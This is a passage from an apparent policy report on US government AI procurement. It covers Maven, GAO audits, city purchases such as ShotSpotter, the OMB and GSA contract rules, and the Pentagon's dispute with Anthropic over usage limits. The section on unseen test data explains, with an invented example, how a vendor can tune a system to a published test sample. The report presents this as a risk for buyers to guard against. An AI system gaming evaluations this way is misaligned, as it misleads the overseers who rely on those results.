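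A competition for the platform therefore probably would not have prevented the deaths. A rival's software might have shown the same target if it had used the same outdated intelligence. Competition could have helped if the Pentagon had scored vendors on features such as warnings about old data. The Pentagon could also have asked Palantir for such features without a competition, and no public document shows whether it did.

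The Pentagon has kept expanding the system. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, an official said (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to all authorized personnel. In December Poland gave Palantir a $300 million military contract (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*). The growth may mean officials have good reason to think the software was not to blame. It also means Palantir has had no visible commercial reason to worry about the dispute.

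It has become harder to see who in the government is responsible for Maven. Since 2017 the Pentagon has moved Maven out of its intelligence office, split it between NGA and the Chief Digital and AI Office, and then given the latter all of the Maven Smart System. This fall the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office and took most of its leaders' names off its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople declined in late November to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System program.

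### Experts, tests and prices in the other purchases

The other 12 purchases were mostly smaller and less dangerous, and their problems began earlier. VA's claims project lacked the experts to write good criteria for choosing a vendor, and found that the department's standard security terms were too outdated to protect veterans' information. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency relied on data scientists and security experts to oversee the vendor of its network monitoring tool, and reported delays because it had trouble getting those specialists.

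An agency in that position gains little from attracting more bidders, because staff who can't tell a good model from a bad one tend to choose on price. The shortage also affects sole-source purchases, since an official who can't evaluate a product can't bargain over its weaknesses.

Testing the models would help only partly. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithm. If they are right, a contest that ranks models on a fixed test measures the less important factor. Service is hard to judge before the contract starts, although an agency can ask previous customers about it or begin with a small trial.

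Some agencies bought AI without terms written for it. FEMA, for example, couldn't require the vendor of its disaster-planning tool to test the tool after the award. At the General Services Administration, the vendor of a maintenance program offered a chatbot that the agency hadn't requested. GAO warns that accepting AI without terms written for it raises the risk of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable over time.

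FEMA's damage assessment system had a similar weakness. Staff found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected more errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues elsewhere in the country, and FEMA extended the work for another 12 months. By February 2026 it had retired both this system and the planning tool.

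The Army got a clearer warning from the price it was quoted for the targeting AI on its XM-30 combat vehicles. The proposed charge was about $300,000 per vehicle every year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and began looking at cheaper kinds of license. A vendor whose software was already running in some 1,700 vehicles could have asked for the same price with much less risk of refusal.

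A purchase that looks cheap can have the same fee structure. Officials from Project Linchpin, the Army's AI infrastructure program, told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model and forget the cost of the computing needed to run it for years. A competition judged on first-year price would favor the vendor that had moved most of its charges into later years.

VA avoided this kind of dependence with SoKat, which searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It gave one vendor a contract to develop the tool, then ended the project in January 2023 because the tool did not improve on existing ones enough to justify its cost. VA could do this because the tool had never entered production. But staff did not record why it had fallen short, although VA has several other AI projects for preventing suicide.

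Officials at all four agencies told GAO that no policy required them to record such lessons. The inspector general had raised the same concern about Maven in 2022 and recommended that the Pentagon consider using Maven's methods more widely, and defense officials had agreed to review them. Four years later, GAO recommended that all four agencies, including the Pentagon, start collecting lessons systematically, including contract clauses that had worked. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

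## City governments that buy AI without a contest

City employees can often get an AI tool with a purchasing card or just an email address, without explaining the choice to anyone, while federal officials who buy without a contest normally have to explain their choice in writing.

The fullest account of how cities buy AI without a contest is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), by Johnson, Silva and colleagues. They interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, mostly from technology and innovation offices. All seven cities already used AI from outside vendors, and five had no capacity to build their own.

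The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, which skewed the sample toward large ones, and they spoke to no vendors or residents. Their main conclusion, that cities get most of their AI without a solicitation, is a judgment based on interviews rather than a count of purchases. Counting would be hard. One employee said that, as far as they knew, their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had.

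### Four routes past the safety questions

Suppose a city's housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. In a full competition, the city writes a solicitation, scores the offers and negotiates a contract, much as a federal agency does. Some cities also require a council vote. The city can address safety in the solicitation, by asking how often the chatbot gives wrong answers and how the vendor measured that, and in the contract, by requiring the vendor to report and fix serious errors.

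A contest doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask how reliable a product is. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which a panel of ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its project plan and its team's qualifications. A vendor with an unreliable product could score well on both. Another employee said their team never discussed wrong answers with the vendor when it bought a chatbot. But a contest at least gives staff an occasion to ask about reliability, which the other ways of buying mostly don't.

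| Route | Questions before the purchase | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| The city's own solicitation | Whatever staff put in it | Negotiated by the city |
| Purchase under a spending limit, free tool or gift | Often none | Often the vendor's standard terms |
| Order on another government's contract | Those the first government asked | Often those the first government negotiated |
| AI feature added to software the city already has | None about the new feature | Those in the old contract |

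Spending limits let employees make small purchases without involving the purchasing department. A procurement director told the researchers that the limits use price to sort purchases by risk. Price is a reasonable guide to risk for office furniture but not for AI tools, which can do harm even when they are free. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Cities can also acquire donated AI this way, such as the predictive policing software that Palantir gave New Orleans. Free trials can lock governments in to a vendor, as Microsoft's security upgrades did in federal agencies.

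A small city saves months of work when it orders through another government's contract, which officials call piggybacking. But the city and the vendor often don't renegotiate the terms, so anything the first buyer forgot to ask for is missing from the city's deal too.

A city may get AI without buying anything, when a vendor's update adds an AI assistant to software the city has used for years.

Three of the seven cities had responded by creating a separate AI review, in which technology staff assess a tool no matter how the city gets it. The review works best where every request already passes through one system. In another city, departments such as the police could buy cheap technology on their own, and the technology office often learned about the purchases afterwards.

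### What employees said about bargaining

Some vendors cooperated. One that sold autonomous drone technology disclosed where it worked poorly, and the city changed its rules to keep the technology out of those places. Employees told many more stories of vendors who refused basic requests, often claiming the information was proprietary. Three employees asked for accuracy figures broken down by groups such as race or sex and didn't get them. Others couldn't find out whether a vendor would train its models on city data.

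Cities found it hardest to bargain over software they already depended on. Six of the 19 employees described struggling to turn off AI features in products such as office software. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but a city can replace a video call service much more easily than its email system.

Employees' power inside their own government also mattered. One technology director, whom the researchers call Rebecca, worked in a city whose council had made AI reviews mandatory. She ended a purchase when the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed the city's standards. More bidders wouldn't help much in those cities, because the department that wants the tool can ignore the reviewers who found the problem.

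A refusal is also useful only to someone who can interpret the alternative. Employees who got performance figures often didn't know whether the numbers were good. Vendors also tested on private data, so figures from different companies weren't comparable.

### ShotSpotter in Chicago

The AI tools that the interviewed cities had bought or used included gunshot detection. The best-known product, ShotSpotter, uses microphones to pick up possible gunfire, estimate its location and alert the police. Its maker, formerly SST, is now called SoundThinking.

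For years, the company that sells ShotSpotter mainly justified skipping a contest by saying it had no rivals. SST's *Sole Source Document 2016* (2016), in the files of South Bend, Indiana, describes ShotSpotter as "the only system of its type" that US police forces had successfully used since 1995. New Haven, Connecticut, installed its first sensors in 2008 and 2009. When it later wanted to cover a larger area, it named the company as its sole source, and by then its existing equipment was a reason to stay with the same vendor.

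In August 2018 Chicago signed a three-year contract worth up to $33 million by piggybacking on another government's contract. Walker (2022) gave the city council a copy in *Request for Information from Annual Appropriation Committee Hearing*, and its cover page lists the procurement type as "Reference", Chicago's term for this kind of purchase. The contract also has a clause on participation by other government agencies, so another city could probably have piggybacked on it.

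Chicago's ShotSpotter contract was due to end in August 2021. That month the city's Office of Inspector General published *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covered 17 months of alerts. Of 50,176 alerts, 9.1 percent led police to evidence of a gun crime, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. Chicago kept the system anyway, and Walker still described the contract as active in October 2022.

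The 9.1 percent figure doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, because police can arrive at a real shooting and find no casings, victims or witnesses. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and had incomplete data. The data were poor, but the police department was responsible. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the inspector general's complaint that police record-keeping was obstructing a meaningful analysis. Three years into a $33 million contract, the city couldn't tell whether the product worked.

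Outside researchers have made fairer comparisons. A study of Chicago and Kansas City for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, found that police responded faster to ShotSpotter alerts. But in Kansas City the alerts were 15 percent more likely than 911 calls to be classified as unfounded, and neither the number of gunshot victims nor the share of solved cases improved. Philip Cook and Adam Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, for the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, found that during a 12-month trial in Durham, North Carolina, gunshot notifications more than doubled and the median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes. The data were not sufficient to determine whether gun violence changed.

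The newest study is more favorable to ShotSpotter. Six economists compared shooting victims on either side of the borders between Chicago police districts with and without the system, using more than 41,000 cases from 2010 to 2024. Hecke (2026) reports in *Study* that victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference that could amount to 49 lives a year. The difference could also be due to chance, and the economists calculated that it would take about 87 years of data to settle the question.

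They argue a city shouldn't wait for that. The system cost about $9 million a year and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so saving two lives every three years would cover the cost. They estimate a 70 to 99.6 percent chance that benefits exceeded costs, with the higher figure assuming ShotSpotter didn't cause more shootings. This is a good argument against treating an inconclusive study as proof of failure. But the $9 million covers only the contract. Chicago also agreed to pay $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors had charged with murder on the basis of an alert, and $90,000 to settle a suit claiming that police used alerts as a pretext to stop people, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*.

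Mayor Brandon Johnson, who called the system unreliable and blamed it for overpolicing, ended its use in September 2024 over the objections of the police superintendent and most of the council. In 2025 homicides fell by about 32 percent in the neighborhoods where the sensors had been and about 29 percent citywide, so the drop is little evidence for or against the sensors.

### A contest at last, without a winner

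Chicago then held the contest it had skipped in 2018. The City of Chicago's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* (2025) set a deadline of April 2025, and nine firms bid, including SoundThinking. A system had to cover the whole city and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy.

As WTTW News describes it, that target could mean the share of shootings the system detects or the share of its alerts that are correct. If a city has 1,000 shootings a year, and a system reports 950 of them but also sends 950 alerts about fireworks, it has detected 95 percent of the shootings, but half of its alerts are false. A vendor can detect more shootings by making the system more sensitive, but that usually makes a larger share of its alerts false. The city needs to set a target for both measures because false alerts can bring residents face to face with armed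 officers.

By spring 2026 the city still hadn't chosen a winner, and it was unclear whether any product met the requirements. In October the chief procurement officer announced plans to try out several technologies (Hecke 2026, *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*). In November the council gave her 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The mayor's doubts about the technology probably explain as much of the delay as the contest does.

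Detroit is also opening its purchase to rivals. Its police chief said in May 2026 that ShotSpotter had been the only option when the city started but that "now there are other options", according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026). He asked for a nine-month, $2.06 million extension with SoundThinking to allow time to read the proposals.

Evolv sells a similar product, AI scanners that look for weapons at school entrances. In 2024 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The proposed settlement would ban unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years. Evolv said the inquiry concerned old marketing materials, according to NBC 5 Chicago. The schools in Utica, New York, had already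 canceled after an incident in 2022, but Baltimore's signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal while the FTC was still investigating, as Government Technology reported. A school district can't easily investigate a vendor's advertising, and the FTC's allegations came too late for Baltimore to use them before signing.

### The GovAI Coalition

City buyers have also tried acting together. San José's privacy staff and other governments found vendors reluctant to answer questions about their products. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The GovAI Coalition now has more than 600 member organizations.

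Its best-known tool is a fact sheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and known limits. It also publishes standard contract terms that require a vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix the problems, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system. A small city can copy both documents for free, which helps staff who don't know what to ask.

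Vendors fill in the sheet, partly because the coalition requires it of those that want to join. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read the 39 completed sheets that the coalition had received by October 2025 and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Many vendors explained clearly what their product was for, but 21 of the 39 sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure without a number. The results in the other sheets were hard to use. One vendor claimed 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", and none of the reported tests used public data.

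The vendors' reasons were mostly commercial. Companies treated the sheets as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry, and they feared rivals could get anything they wrote through public records requests. Some couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. All the vendors interviewed had 200 employees or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about whether the largest companies would cooperate.

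There is less evidence on the contract terms. Most of the cities in the 2024 interviews planned to adopt selected clauses, but neither study counted how many vendors had signed them. Interviewed employees also described vendors who wouldn't change their standard terms for a single city.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheets to start a conversation and judging quality by trials, audits and other buyers' experience. Joint testing looks like the most promising of these for small cities. If a proper test of a chatbot hypothetically costs $100,000, no city will run one before buying a $20,000 subscription. A hundred cities could share the test for $1,000 each and put the same questions to every vendor. Piggybacking could then benefit the public, because every city that ordered from a first contract with good test and audit rights would get those rights too.

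The coalition currently lets each member decide how to use the sheet, so a vendor that skips the performance question may face no penalty. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that states require completed sheets before they award or renew a contract. Renewal is the better time to require them, because by then a city that has kept records can check the vendor's answers against them.

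## Safety terms in US federal AI buying rules, 2024 to 2026

Federal agencies get many of their safety terms for AI from two central offices, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the General Services Administration (GSA). OMB sent agencies three memos on buying AI between October 2024 and December 2025. GSA put its own contract clause into force in October 2026.

The memos don't govern most military AI. OMB exempted national security systems from the first two and only encouraged agencies to apply the third to them. The Pentagon has its own policy, including a memo calling for "any lawful use" clauses. OMB's rules matter most to civilian buyers, such as the benefits agency buying claims software.

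The table compares the three memos with GSA's first draft. OMB's April 2025 memo replaced the 2024 one. The December 2025 memo added to the April one, so agencies still have to follow both.

| | OMB, October 2024 | OMB, April 2025 | OMB, December 2025 | GSA's draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | Compare general-purpose AI products, including on safety | Test offered products as far as practicable | None; vendor supplies documents | None |
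| Monitoring | Regular checks of AI that affects rights or safety | Regular checks of AI systems generally | Users report untruthful or biased answers | Government may run its own tests at any time |
| Incident reporting | Serious AI failures, normally within 72 hours | None | None beyond user feedback | Security incidents within 72 hours |
| Portability | Data and models, with no exit fees | Data and models | None | Export of all government data in open formats |
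| Use restrictions | Consider having vendors block unlawful uses | None | Vendor supplies its use policy | No refusals based on vendor policy |

### The 2024 memo

The 2024 memo, M-24-18, covered safety most extensively. Its text is in the AGORA database of AI policies as *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024). An agency buying a general-purpose chatbot for its staff had to compare the available products on performance, cost, safety, security and trustworthiness under the expected conditions of use. The vendor had to provide its test results and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. OMB encouraged agencies to have these documents cover particular dangers, including invented facts, dangerous advice and information about chemical and biological weapons.

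Contracts also had to require vendors, as far as practicable, to report serious AI failures within 72 hours or on a timetable suited to their severity. Each agency would define "serious failure". OMB's examples included harm to people's rights or safety and damage to critical infrastructure.

OMB argued in its memo that strong competition could lower some of AI's risks because "vendors compete to reduce risks to security and safety". This can only happen if buyers compare vendors on safety, which the memo required for general-purpose AI.

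Agencies had little time to apply OMB's memo of September 24, 2024. Its general rules covered solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memo's date, and OMB rescinded the memo eleven days later, on April 3. Its rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety took effect in December 2024 and lasted about four months. Very few purchases can therefore be used to judge whether the comparisons the memo required would have led agencies to safer products.

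### Unseen test data and the ability to leave

The replacement, OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), dropped the 72-hour rule, the red-teaming documents and the required safety comparison. OMB also dropped the claim that vendors would compete to be safer, and described competition as a way to get the best products at lower cost.

OMB kept a rule that makes it harder for vendors to game tests. Agencies must write contracts that let them check an AI system regularly, for example every quarter. When agencies run an independent check, they must use test data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it. In 2024 the rule covered only AI that affects rights or safety, but OMB has since extended it to AI contracts generally.

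In an invented example, vendor A's claims software misjudges 0.5 percent of files, whether or not they are in the agency's published sample. Vendor B has tuned its software to that sample, so it misjudges 0.3 percent of the sample files but 1.5 percent of all others.

| Test | Expected errors, A | Expected errors, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 published files | 10 | 6 |
| 2,000 unseen files | 10 | 30 |
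| 200 unseen files | 1 | 3 |

B scores higher than A on the published files but much lower on 2,000 unseen ones. With only 200 unseen files, B would score at least as well as A more than one time in five by chance. A useful test therefore needs many files that someone has already judged correctly. These are expensive to produce, and an agency can't safely reuse them once a vendor has seen them.

Keeping the files secret is also difficult when the vendor runs the model on its own computers, because the agency has to send the files there to test the model. OMB suggested that agencies consider building a test environment on government systems, but that works only if the vendor agrees to install its product there.

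The rule on unseen data applies to checks during the contract. Before the award, agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". An office short of time can decide that testing isn't practicable, so this requirement is not much stronger than encouragement.

If a check finds a problem, the agency needs some way to make the vendor fix it. OMB therefore requires contracts to protect against lock-in, for example through training for agency staff, data and models that the agency can move elsewhere, rights to code written under the contract, and clear licensing and pricing. A vendor that expects the agency to find its errors, and knows the agency could leave, has a commercial reason to fix them. VA had neither such checks nor the ability to leave when its health records system began losing orders.

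OMB also weakened its protections for sharing test results. Under the 2024 memo, contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing how they tested a product or what they found. The 2025 memo protects only internal disclosure, so a vendor can presumably now bargain for a term that keeps a bad result from the public and from city governments considering the same product.

The April memo also excludes AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors, which is how some cities got AI without a contest.

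### Documents about truth and bias

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, turned the order into contract requirements. A model must acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

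Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its training data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The summaries often list known risks and test scores, so agencies may learn something about safety even though the memo has another purpose. Agencies can also use the documents to score competing offers, but only if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. Without those criteria, an agency may have to choose on price even after collecting vendors' safety documents.

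This memo does not require agencies to do their own testing. OMB also acknowledged that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets depends on the model developer's willingness to cooperate.

The memo is stricter about enforcement than OMB's April guidance, which only encouraged agencies to make vendors fix unacceptable behavior or return to an earlier version of the system. In the memo, OMB told agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors are therefore more clearly at risk of losing a contract over a biased chatbot than over an unreliable one, unless the unreliable one gives false answers.

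An agency can measure truthfulness at least partly by asking an AI system questions with known answers. Neutrality is much harder to score, because officials must first agree on what a neutral answer would be. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### GSA's clause, from draft to contract

GSA released the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. The release followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup" with the AI company Anthropic. The draft would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred those systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies.

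GSA added that this did not require vendors to retrain their models. Vendors would apparently have had to switch off filters they had placed around a model, but could have kept refusals they had trained into it.

In 2024, by contrast, OMB had told agencies to consider contract terms under which vendors would help block uses that broke law or policy, for example by having the system refuse certain prompts. The two rules don't formally conflict, because one covers unlawful requests and the other covers lawful ones. But a model often can't distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones, so a vendor that must never block a lawful request will probably let more unlawful ones through.

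The same draft set strict terms for product safety. The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, and the vendor would have to supply the tools for running them. The benchmarks would count as government data, which vendors could not use for training. This ban would help when tests ran on a vendor's computers, though the agency would still have to trust the vendor to comply. Before replacing a model, the vendor would have to make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days of access to the new one, or 15 days for a minor version. The vendor would also have to let agencies export their documents and chat histories in open formats.

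When every contract includes the same clause, vendors can't compete on what it covers. A standard testing requirement helps careful vendors, because rivals can't underbid them by refusing to be tested. But if every contract requires the same broad license, an agency can't choose a vendor with stricter limits on use, even if it wants to.

Industry objected to the first draft, and GSA published a narrower one in June. The new draft no longer barred refusals based on vendor policy, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft also limited the government's license to the purposes of each contract and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a requirement to maximize the use of American models.

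GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. The most important objection for safety was that most contractors can't keep some of the promises it requires. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that most contractors use someone else's model, so they can't stop the developer from reviewing conversations or make it reveal how the model works. The coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when the developer refuses to cooperate.

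The coalition has an interest in lower liability, but the problem it describes is real. Small vendors gave a similar reason for leaving parts of the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet blank. If many developers sold comparable models, a contractor that faced liability could switch to a developer that accepted the terms. With only a few developers to choose from, the contractor may have to either make a promise it can't keep or lose the sale.

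PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called some of the rule's obligations unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the "unbiased AI principles".

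GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, and officials may add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the language on "unbiased" AI is gone. Vendors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The government can still test the model for bias and safety, and can suspend its use at any time.

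The clause now explicitly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which narrows the gap that OMB left for AI inside office software. But GSA compromised with contractors on responsibility for other companies' models. A prime contractor must make its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The contractor's liability for the cost of shutting a system down after a termination for cause is capped at 25 percent of the order, which would be $1 million on a $4 million order.

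The final clause also overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it. Because GSA removed the rule against refusals, the clause leaves more room for use restrictions than the March draft did, but how much more depends on how officials read the word "conflict".

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model, and tests run by the buyer. An agency with access to both models can run the same files through each to check whether the new one is worse, which it would have little time to do if it knew only when the old one would be withdrawn.

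Vendors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less accurate or less well guarded. If the claims software starts misreading a form that Congress has just created, but the vendor has changed nothing and no one has broken into the system, the vendor may not have to tell the agency under either rule. The 2024 rule could have covered that failure if it harmed claimants' rights.

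### One-dollar chatbots

In August 2025 GSA announced nearly free AI offers under OneGov, a program in which it negotiates for the whole government. OpenAI offered agencies a business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for less than 50 cents.

These offers resemble Microsoft's free security upgrades, except that several rivals made them within weeks of one another. An agency could take all three for under $3, let staff try them, and compare. Because prices were so low, vendors had to attract users in other ways, somewhat as English hospitals did after the government fixed their prices. But a vendor, unlike a hospital, could accept first-year losses if it expected staff to get used to its product and the agency to pay full price later.

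OMB had already encouraged agencies, in a footnote to its April 2025 memo, to favor vendors that avoid exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending on one supplier. But the memo's contract terms applied only to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, 180 days after its date, and to renewals after that, so the August offers came before the lock-in protections took effect.

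OpenAI's introductory price was due to end in August 2026. The renewal would show whether vendors still compete for an agency's business or the agency has come to depend on OpenAI, because by then it would be harder to leave. As with Microsoft's upgrades, the current vendor can charge more than a rival, by up to the cost of switching. That cost includes the time staff need to learn a new product and rebuild saved instructions.

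Exporting the data would make switching easier, but staff would still have to learn the new product. An agency that had kept two chatbots in regular use could switch much more easily and hold a real competition at renewal. The purchase price is a poor guide to which agencies can do this, because the license costs $1 either way.

In August 2025, GSA also launched USAi, a platform where agency staff can use models from several companies. It could reduce vendor lock-in because staff learn GSA's interface rather than a vendor's, and the agency can change the model behind it. Staff can compare the models on their own work.

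Side-by-side use shows which model writes clearer summaries or follows instructions better. It is worse at revealing errors that a model states confidently, because users who need a legal summary usually can't spot every mistake in it. It also can't show how well a company protects its computers. To assess both, agencies need the unseen test data that OMB described, or help from specialists.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI models, could help. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OMB let agencies count its test reports toward what they had to collect from vendors. In March 2026, GSA and the center announced a joint effort to improve the evaluation of AI for federal purchases, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website whose account is imprecise about other dates. Sharing one test would save agencies money,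 as it would for cities, but vendors could tune their systems to it, so the center would have to keep replacing the questions.

### What spending figures leave out

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports that federal AI contracts have grown significantly. This growth doesn't show whether agencies have more vendors to choose from, because the extra money can go to the same few companies, as most of it has in the Pentagon's joint cloud program.

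Even exact figures for each vendor's share of AI spending would be a weak measure of dependence on that vendor. If all 24 of the largest civilian and military agencies had accepted OpenAI's $1-per-agency offer, the records would show $24 in spending on a product that hundreds of thousands of people might use every day. Spending on an AI assistant included in an office software license may not be recorded as AI spending.

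Contract data also usually name the prime contractor. When Palantir built Anthropic's Claude into the Maven Smart System, a count of payments to prime contractors would have attributed the money to Palantir and would not have shown the military's growing dependence on Claude. The data do not always separate money spent from the contract ceiling, which is the most an agency could spend, so a ranking by ceilings would have overstated Palantir's share.

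## The Pentagon and the frontier AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The military's dependence on Claude became public in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use the model. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, and the Pentagon spent more than six months replacing Claude with products from rival frontier companies (firms that build the most advanced models).

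### Four agreements and one model

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) agreements worth up to $200 million each to build AI prototypes. The four would compete for orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. The announcement and the contract papers released since don't show clearly how the Pentagon chose the four companies. GAO would not have reviewed the choice, because these were other transaction agreements.

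Anthropic had a head start. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic had also passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance. The fullest account of its work for the government is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed.

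Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Microsoft's version of OpenAI's technology already had approval for the most secret work, but connecting a model to classified systems still takes a lot of effort, and Michael said he couldn't simply turn on a few others.

### What Anthropic would not drop

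In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

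Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. That is a claim about product safety, much like the drone vendor's when it told a city where its technology worked poorly. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That is a view about what the law should forbid, and elected officials have a stronger claim than a company to decide that.

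In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told staff to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who had criticized Microsoft's free upgrades, interprets the second instruction as covering technical protections as well as contract terms. On her reading, staff should also avoid models that refuse lawful requests.

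Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense needs.

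Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments. The formal decision, dated March 3, was narrower than Hegseth's post, excluding Anthropic only from purchases for national security systems. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

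### Who interprets a limit, and who can enforce it

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It said the Pentagon had accepted bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on high-stakes automated decisions. The first two seemed similar to the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its contract.

OpenAI's original contract terms instead barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders, according to *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026). On March 2, after a backlash from users and AI workers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data bought from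 commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

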